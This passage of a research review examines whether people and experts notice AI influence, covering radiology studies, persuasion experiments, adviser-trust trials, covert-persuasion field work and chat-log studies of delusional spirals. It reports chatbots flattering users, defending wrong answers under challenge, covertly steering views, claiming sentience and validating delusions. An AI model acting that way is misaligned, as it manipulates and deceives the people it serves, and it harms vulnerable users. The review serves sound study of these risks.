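The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where its AI was right would see little sign that wrong suggestions mislead its radiologists.

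The size of these drops probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the grades.

An AI can also mislead an expert by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They had no wrong statement to catch. Of the medical studies, this one is the most similar to a chatbot that steers by omission, although it was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

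Even the best professionals may have this problem. Requarth cites a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became less sensitive to difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but a skilled reader has more accuracy to lose from a mediocre assistant.

### How the advice is presented

The way an AI presents a wrong answer can change how often experts follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 real cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the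 model's mistakes in place and added none.

When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. They did so 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis, and about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because doctors normally compare several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps the list made radiologists feel that GPT-4 had already done the comparison.

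These percentages are based on few errors. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the cases it got wrong also varied by format. Step-by-step reasoning raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone, but it had no clear advantage over the other formats when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

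Even so, if the format makes as much difference as the experiment suggests, an operator could make experts more likely to accept a recommendation without changing its content. Experts would not detect this influence by checking the diagnosis for errors.

### Routine use

Experts who work with an AI every day may gradually lose some of the skill they need to check it. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals had introduced an AI that marks growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, so the drop is early evidence of lost skill but doesn't prove it.

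Professionals can also use a tool routinely without realising that it is poor. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked its predictions against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how the model performs across a whole population. For the same reason, they could not judge whether a chatbot favoured one company's drug in a small share of its answers.

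### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Professionals who doubt an AI's answer often ask it to justify itself. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of what happens when they do. In the study, 72 BCG employees sent 4,339 prompts to GPT-4 while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of the prompts asked the model to clarify or defend its suggestions.

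GPT-4 usually defended its original conclusion, and did so more intensely as the consultants pushed harder. It first added statistics and other supporting detail. When challenged further, it offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, and then a wider mix of logical arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. It might admit a small error but keep the recommendation that the error had supported.

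This research comes closest to a study of professionals as targets of AI persuasion, although nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade the consultants. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, thinks users end up persuaded or worn down. Walsh's account supports the claim about the model's tactics but does not include a measure of how much the consultants' opinions changed.

Stephen Downes objects on his website that the study used a model from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. He also thinks that a model told to validate its answer is only imitating what people do. That seems a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help a consultant who asked for a justification in order to test the answer and got persuasion instead.

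The study is compatible with Tomaino's finding that people who argue back are persuaded less. Composing an objection reminds people of their own reasons, while reading the reply exposes them to more of the model's. A professional could get the benefit of objecting without reading the model's replies by writing down their objections and checking them outside the chat. Walsh recommends such outside checks, along with a separate AI that criticises the first one's answers.

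### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

People who persuade others for a living might be the best equipped to recognise persuasion by an AI, but so far researchers have mostly tested whether they can persuade as well as an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI models or human persuaders, without learning which.

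The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the political issues together, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. AI moved opinions by about 13 points. A group of 19 professional canvassers, whose median experience was around 10,000 conversations, moved opinions by 6.9 points.

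The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw its instructions. They also reread their old conversations, with figures showing how much each conversation had persuaded the other person, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

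The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

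The AI was also better at persuading people to give away money. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, which gave people concrete facts about what donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

The debaters and canvassers in these experiments were the persuaders, and the targets were ordinary survey participants, so the results don't show how well a champion debater would resist the AI. The coached debaters had learned in detail how the AI worked and still couldn't match it, but people can often recognise a technique they can't perform. However, there was little technique to recognise here, because the AI supplied facts and arguments as a good adviser would, but more of them.

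### Better-informed listeners

Listeners were poor at noticing which persuaders were making false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed people. It was 5.4 points among people at the 75th percentile of knowledge about the issue, compared with 7.0 points at the 25th. These figures measure the gap between two persuaders, so they don't show whether knowledge protects people from AI. For example, the gap would be 5.4 points if the AI moved well-informed people by 9 points and humans moved them by 3.6, but also if the AI moved them by 14 and humans by 8.6.

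The older finding that knowledgeable people change their opinions less makes the first possibility more likely. But knowing more about a policy than most survey participants is very different from working on it professionally.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. An expert who took one piece of bad advice might recover from it in the same way, unless they had already acted on it.

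### Experts as targets

No published experiment seems to have tested whether professional persuaders, psychologists or AI researchers notice when an AI has been instructed to persuade them. Requarth, writing in May 2026, knew of no study that had followed scientists using AI in their own field to look for changes in their thinking that they hadn't noticed.

Requarth thinks scientists may be somewhat more resistant to AI influence than other people, but not immune. One of his colleagues, a neuroscientist who uses AI to improve her grant proposals, told him she wasn't worried because her mind was active and she didn't feel bound by the AI's comments. She can probably tell when a comment gets the science wrong. But a comment can also make one problem in a draft seem more important than the others, so she could reject every suggestion and still end up with a different idea of what the proposal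 should be about.

Knowledge of the subject, skill in persuasion and training about bias might each protect people from an AI's influence, probably in different ways. Knowledge of the subject helped the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study reject wrong suggestions. Skill in persuasion might help someone see that an argument is one-sided, although nobody has tested this with an AI. AI researchers already know that an operator can give a model hidden instructions, which is roughly what Orchinik and Rand's warning told ordinary users. The researchers may therefore have some of the same partial protection, if they think of it while they are working. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee protection, since there are reports of engineers drawn into false beliefs by chatbots.

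An experiment could test this by giving experts an assistant that has a hidden slant for a random half of them, and having them use it for a real task in their own field. It would have to measure their conclusions as well as their suspicions, and compare the experts with people from other fields. The group with the honest assistant would be essential because psychologists and AI researchers have read a lot about manipulation, and some might report it whether or not it was there.

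## Experiments over repeated conversations and weeks

Most people in these experiments had only one conversation with an AI, but everyday users return to the same assistant many times. Over time, they might notice a bad assistant's mistakes and learn to distrust it. They might also come to trust an assistant that has been right about recipes and tax forms, and then give little scrutiny to the pension it recommends. Single-conversation experiments would overstate AI's long-run influence in the first case and understate it in the second.

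Users might get better or worse at detecting an AI's influence over repeated conversations. Fire commanders develop reliable intuitions because they get rapid, clear feedback, but chatbot users seldom get any. On the other hand, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that an AI that agrees with people increases their trust in it and dependence on it, which could make its influence harder to notice.

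### Five conversations with one adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth would be. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. They could change their answer after each conversation. Everyone had read that the adviser might not always be correct.

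GPT-4.5 was the adviser in the first three experiments. It gave some people the right answer in all of the first four conversations and others the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the person it was advising. This conversation measured how much people relied on it by then.

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned which participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser argued for the wrong answer to that question, however accurate it had been earlier.

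| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser when they received feedback. Without feedback, they showed no sign of learning, and the difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant.

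The 67% supports the other prediction. After seeing the adviser proved right four times, two-thirds of these people let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Only 38% did so among people who had the same adviser but never saw the correct answers. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback therefore protected people from an adviser that was always wrong but made them more vulnerable to one that was wrong only once. An operator who wanted to mislead users about a single subject could exploit this by keeping the assistant accurate about everything else.

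The first two experiments included an adviser that was right half the time, and ended with a question people were unsure about. With feedback, people switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. People this unsure might have switched about 40% of the time anyway, so even the adviser that was always wrong had some influence after feedback exposed its four errors. Without feedback, the three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

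### Why people didn't learn on their own

People without feedback resisted many of the adviser's false claims. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Resisting false claims did not make them warier of the adviser in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

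Older research had suggested that people can do better. In an experiment by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), people learned how good an adviser was without any feedback. The advisers guessed the dates of historical events, so people could recognize a bad adviser from an obviously wrong date, such as 1450 for the American constitution. An adviser choosing between two plausible answers can't make such an obvious mistake, and a chatbot can also explain away an answer that looks odd.

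The design of the new experiments also made learning harder. The researchers chose questions so that each person was confidently right about half of the topics they discussed first and confidently wrong about the other half, which made their own knowledge useless for checking the adviser. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own job can check it much better, so people may learn more without feedback in everyday use than they did in the experiments. But people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know.

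People can also be misled when they use their own opinions to judge an adviser. Jones and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung in which people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Trusting such advisers is reasonable for someone who is usually right, but a sycophantic chatbot would always pass this test, however inaccurate it was.

### Mistaken or deceptive?

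After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser. In the first experiment, those who had received feedback were good at judging how often it had said incorrect things. On a seven-point scale, they rated the always-right adviser 3.0, the half-right one 4.6 and the always-wrong one 5.6. They were much less clear about the reason. The always-wrong adviser had been instructed to argue for a wrong answer, but they rated that explanation (5.9) about as likely as honest error (5.7).

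They had detected the errors but not the steering. A bad adviser deserves little trust on the next question whatever its motives, but missing the steering matters more if the adviser is slanted on some subjects and accurate on others. A user who attributes its mistakes to ignorance has no reason to look for a pattern in them or ask who benefits.

Even people without feedback had some sense that something was wrong. In the second experiment, they rated both the half-right and the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0). In the third, unlike in the second, they also rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive. These suspicions did not reduce their reliance on it. They gave the ratings at the end, when asked directly, so some of the suspicion may have come too late to help.

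Even when people were told the truth about each answer, their trust in the adviser did not fully match its influence on them. Participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, though it had just changed most of their minds. People who have almost no idea of the answer may still prefer a fluent argument from a source they distrust to a guess.

### Human advisers, flattery and careful thinking

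The fourth experiment replaced the students with people recruited online and compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone received feedback. Decision-makers ultimately sided with GPT-5 in 83% of all conversations, compared with 65% for the human advisers.

Only the AI became more persuasive when it had a good record. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. The humans often didn't know the subject, and when they argued for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Such bad explanations may have kept the humans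 from getting credit for right answers.

The human advisers were strangers with no expertise, and the researchers called both them and GPT-5 "an advisor", so this result doesn't show that people trust AI more than a knowledgeable person. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, while those who talked to a human guessed at chance level.

The same experiment gives the best estimate of how quickly trust grows. GPT-5 won 74% of its first disagreements in the group where it was right half the time, and 90% of its last disagreements after a perfect record. This increase was statistically significant, but using a different starting point gave weaker evidence (p = 0.098), and the planned analysis found no significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI and lose it when they see mistakes. But some of GPT-5's early success must come from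 its arguments, because in the third experiment, seeing only the AI's answer persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

Across all four experiments, an AI model labelled the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was most closely associated with success. When the adviser flattered someone in its opening message, the odds that they would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, equivalent to a rise from a 50% to a 71% chance. People who are already starting to agree may attract more praise, so the researchers also accounted for what the person had written first. But they didn't randomly assign the flattery, and it can't be essential, because GPT-5 used it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

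People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were slightly more resistant. Those one standard deviation higher changed to the adviser's answer about 4 percentage points less often. Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. Few of them were real experts, as only 3% of ratings were at the advanced level, so this result is compatible with the advantage of very experienced radiologists.

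When the adviser in these experiments argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements 94% of the time and almost never misled people with true statements alone. Two researchers who read the transcripts agreed less on which statements were misleading than on any other tactic. If users can't learn to distrust an adviser that repeatedly tells them falsehoods, they are unlikely to learn to distrust one that only leaves things out.

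All five conversations took place in one sitting and averaged little more than a minute each. Participants earned no bonus for correct answers, so some may not have cared enough to look for a pattern. GPT-4.5 also sometimes abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend, and across the experiments this rose from under 1% of first conversations to 9% of fifth ones. Some of the apparent resistance late in a session therefore came from the model no longer arguing for its assigned answer.

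### Absorbing a bias through practice

An AI can also influence people over many encounters without arguing for anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, classifying 65% of the sets as "sad".

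A new group of people first judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more. After each answer, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the two answers differed.

Their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, also shifted toward "sad", from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who had worked alone had become less biased with practice, so repetition had the opposite effect with a biased AI. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such drift. The drift was smaller when people saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, which suggests that part of the effect came from their view of AI as an authority.

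According to Glickman and Sharot, participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them, and this made them more susceptible. The model's bias stayed the same, but it chose "sad" about 15 percentage points more often than participants did at the start and only about 4 points more often by the end. The smaller gap may explain why the influence is hard to notice, since participants had much less disagreement with the model to alert them to its bias.

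People's judgments improved when they worked with an accurate model, so learning from the model was reasonable, but they had no good way to tell whether theirs was accurate. They also had little else to go on, because they saw the faces for only half a second. An opinion about abortion or a religious belief probably drifts much less easily, because people have reasons for it, memories connected to it, and friends who share it.

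### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of long-term covert persuasion. The eight-week field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their view.

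Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a binary question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The covert chatbot may therefore have had no effect, or a true effect of around 0.12, which would still be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

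The result doesn't by itself show whether participants noticed any influence. They may have overlooked a remark about the policy, or recognised it as an attempt to persuade them and dismissed it. Either way, their opinion would stay the same. The small effect could be due to limited exposure, a weak method or real resistance.

The dose depends on how often people brought the subject up, and few people discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot every week. If one covert conversation on the policy were as persuasive as the open one, and none of the effect faded, one conversation for every 11 users over the eight weeks would produce an average shift of 0.034. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of an effect remained after a month. If the conversations happened at an even rate and their effects faded at that speed, about half of the total effect would remain at the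 end, so the same shift would take one conversation for every five users.

Hiding the aim also seems to weaken persuasion. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, concealment cut the assistant's effect on people's choices from 34 points to 14. If concealment weakened persuasion by the same proportion in the field experiment, about one relevant conversation for every two users would be enough to produce its result. This estimate relies on numbers from different tasks, but it shows that few relevant conversations and a weaker method could together explain the result even if nobody resisted. If the typical participant discussed the policy many times, that explanation fails, and resistance or a very poor method becomes much more likely.

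The results from the open conversation group are also evidence against a general resistance to AI arguments. People in that group were just as free to reject what they read, and the AI's aim was obvious, yet their views moved a good deal. Any resistance would have to be specific to arguments people meet while doing something else. That is possible, because a user who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to think about an aside on tariffs. But that inattention would stop protecting the user as soon as they asked about tariffs.

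Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. Simon had already argued in September 2026 that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than it looks. Tadepalli (2026) went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, written shortly before the field experiment appeared, arguing that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. The lack of visible effects is weak evidence about covert influence, which is hard to see without a comparison group. The field experiment had a comparison group, so it gives the sceptics much better support.

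The conclusion is convincing for subjects that users rarely raise. It applies much less to shopping, health, money or personal quarrels, where users raise the subject themselves and want a recommendation. People in the shopping experiments asked about books willingly, just as a voter might ask a chatbot which party has the better housing policy.

### Companions and daily use

Other long trials have studied how chatbots affect people's feelings and relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. Its measures included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot, problematic use and how people perceived the chatbot.

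*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to raise or lower, in small steps, how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings on qualities such as whether the AI seemed cold or warm and whether it was more like a tool or a friend. The main studies tested a single exposure, with 1,506 people and a follow-up after a month, and repeated exposure, for which 2,028 people signed up.

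Ratings of warmth show whether people perceive how an AI behaves, while scores for loneliness or dependence can show how it affects them. To test whether people are aware of that influence, researchers would need to ask them how much the chatbot has changed their loneliness and compare the average answer with the measured effect. Douglas and Sutton used a similar method to study conspiracy theories. The method would suit companion chatbots well, because someone who has grown dependent over a month may remember having always felt that way.

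### Durations nobody has tested

Several studies cover long periods only because they followed up with participants after one short exposure. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found in a small experiment that chatbots' effects on people's moral judgments were still present two weeks later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) ran an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people, some of whom talked to an AI, and surveyed 3,412 of the participants again after five weeks.

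The longest experiment on continued contact with an AI that covertly pushes a view seems to be Kalla's, which lasted eight weeks and covered one policy. No experiment appears to have run for six months or a year, and none appears to have asked the same users at intervals whether they had begun to suspect their assistant. Jones and colleagues point out that real use can involve hundreds of conversations over months and years, and that its effects could differ substantially from those of five short chats.

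No one has tested an assistant that gives honest advice for a long time and then changes its aim. The 67% result suggests that this would be the most dangerous case, but that result rests on four correct answers in a single sitting. A year of good advice might make users far more trusting, but they would also remember how the assistant answered before the change, which users of an assistant that was always slanted could not.

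The adviser experiments also did not test delayed feedback. Researchers showed participants the correct answer either immediately or never. In real life, the results of a diet, an investment or a career move become clear months later, if at all, and depend on luck and everything else the person did as well as on the quality of the advice. Nobody knows how much people would still learn with that delay.

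## Chat logs and case reports of long AI use

The longest experiment on covert AI persuasion lasted eight weeks, but many people have used the same chatbot for a year or more. Chat logs, support groups and medical case reports record what happened to some of them, including divorces, lost jobs and hospital stays. No ethical experiment could risk causing these outcomes. Logs also show what people write when no researcher is asking them about bias, so any suspicion or regret they express is unprompted.

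Chat logs and case reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who leaves a partner after months of discussing the relationship with ChatGPT might have left anyway. The records also rarely show how common a case is, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. Support groups mostly hear from people who have realised something went wrong, or from their families. Users who never noticed an influence are the least likely to appear in the records, although they matter most for measuring detection.

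### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often conversations go wrong. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated each one for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgments to Claude, or let it make personal decisions for them.

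The most common severe risk was false belief, which the models found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In the conversations that risked false belief, Claude tended to agree with what the user already suspected, sometimes with an emphatic "CONFIRMED", and the user built on its answer. It seldom invented facts. Users rarely tested their beliefs against reality, and most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on.

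Users seemed to have already adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written. Many who sent such messages regretted it immediately, and some wrote that the message "wasn't me". Most who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

Feedback could explain this difference. Someone who sends a badly judged message may get an angry reply or be blocked within minutes, but someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them can interpret almost anything as confirmation. The method also exaggerates the difference, because the models used regret as one sign that a user had acted against their own values. They probably missed many people who sent such a message and never regretted it.

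Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values. People who leave ratings aren't typical users, but the pattern matches Cheng and colleagues' experiment, in which people rated a sycophantic AI's answers more highly and some called it objective.

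These low rates are uncertain. In a validation test, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a person's rating on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for measuring something so rare. If the models wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study probably also missed some cases, because the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time. It would not count a user who regretted Claude's advice a month later, or one who regretted it but never told Claude.

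A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people were affected. If adopted false beliefs were spread evenly over all conversations, about one in five people who have 500 conversations a year would adopt at least one that year. The cases are probably concentrated among far fewer people, but data on single conversations can't show how many.

### Delusional spirals

In the most serious cases, which researchers and journalists call delusional spirals, a false belief grows over weeks or months of conversation until it takes over the person's life. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half contained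 discussions of AI sentience. One person started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in its next few messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to bring it up.

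Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary users. They found some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just written, which chatbots do in all sorts of conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives current chatbots conversation histories based on the logs of 18 people who reported such spirals, and tests how the chatbots reply. These newer chatbots still showed the same kinds of behaviour. This method can show what another chatbot would have written, but not whether the user would have believed it.

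*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger collection of cases, 185 reports sent to a support group called the Human Line Project. Users sent 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others sent the other 90. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The median length of use was 12 months among the reports that gave one. Four reports described a death by suicide.

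Morrin and colleagues warn that these reports can't establish what caused the harm or how common it is. The people who sent them chose to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. People who are becoming ill may also use a chatbot more, so heavy use could be an early symptom as well as a cause.

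*You're Not Crazy*, a clinical case report, describes a woman whose psychosis returned after she stopped taking antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively. Any of these could have contributed. Chatbot use may well have made her condition worse, but her case alone can't show how much, even with a detailed medical history.

### How people realised what had happened

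Other people often see the problem before the user does. Loss of insight, or failing to recognise that one's beliefs are a sign of illness, appeared in about 60% of the accounts by relatives and others but only 22% of those by users. Some of this gap is inevitable, because people who report their own harm have already recognised at least part of it. Relatives may also have reported more severe cases. Still, relatives' accounts show what self-reports miss, and suggest that a worried partner's opinion often doesn't change the user's mind.

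Neither Moore and colleagues nor Morrin and colleagues counted the ways users came to recognise what had happened, so the evidence on this is individual stories. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory that he came to believe could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and its replies kept reassuring him. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, whose reply put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

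A second AI helped Brooks, perhaps mainly because it hadn't seen the long conversation. When The New York Times gave Gemini and Claude parts of that conversation to continue, both encouraged the theory much as ChatGPT had. A second AI can also make things worse. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which users believed they had a special cosmic role and often cited other AI systems' answers as further proof.

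People can check on their own by looking for outward signs instead of trying to judge their own minds. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a post written for people in the middle of such conversations, lists several. For example, the chatbot may have chosen a name for itself, often "Nova", or worked with the user on a supposed breakthrough in AI safety involving evolution or recursion. Someone who recognises these signs learns that many other people have had the same seemingly unique experience.

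Recognising a problem doesn't always end a user's relationship with a chatbot. One user in the logs Moore and colleagues studied told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied. The user then forgave it, reasoning that it hadn't known it was lying, and promised not to abandon it.

### Engineers who were drawn in

In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language, concluded that it was sentient and published some of his conversations with it. Google rejected his conclusion and later fired him, saying he had broken its data security rules. Lemoine did not change his mind, so his case is an example of undetected influence only if he was wrong.

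A software engineer who writes online as blaked gave a clearer account in 2023. He had worked in technology for more than ten years, had studied AI safety, and had thought Lemoine's claims were crazy. He then spent several days talking to an AI character he had set up as a girlfriend. He fell in love with the character and began planning a better model for it to run on, one with a memory of all their conversations.

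He knew throughout that he was talking to a language model, and he understood how it worked. That knowledge even helped him explain away his doubts. He reasoned that human personalities are also just stories running on hardware, so the character was as real as he was. The illusion broke by accident when he restarted the conversation with the same prompt and the character cheerfully described how she manipulated people. He noticed how far his own feelings and judgment had moved only when the character suddenly changed.

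He was also depressed at the time and had recently come out of a relationship, which may have mattered more than his knowledge of AI. Two cases can't show how often engineers have such experiences, because many thousands of engineers were using chatbots by then and those who felt nothing unusual had no reason to publish an account.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can quickly notice a sudden change in how much an AI flatters them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more agreeable. Within days, users were complaining and sharing examples, including ChatGPT's praise for a joke business idea and for someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

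These users remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before and could compare their conversations with other people's. Flattery is also easier to spot in a stranger's screenshot than in a reply about one's own marriage. The complaints don't show what share of users noticed.

In OpenAI's tests before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Many people had evidently grown attached to a model that was by then well known for flattering its users.

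In most of the dated reports in the Human Line Project's collection, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period began with the GPT-4o update and a new feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but add that the concentration of cases may simply reflect growing use. The faulty update lasted only a few days, so it can't directly explain cases that began months later.

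### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

The people in these cases knew they were talking to an AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested what happens when people don't know. They used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

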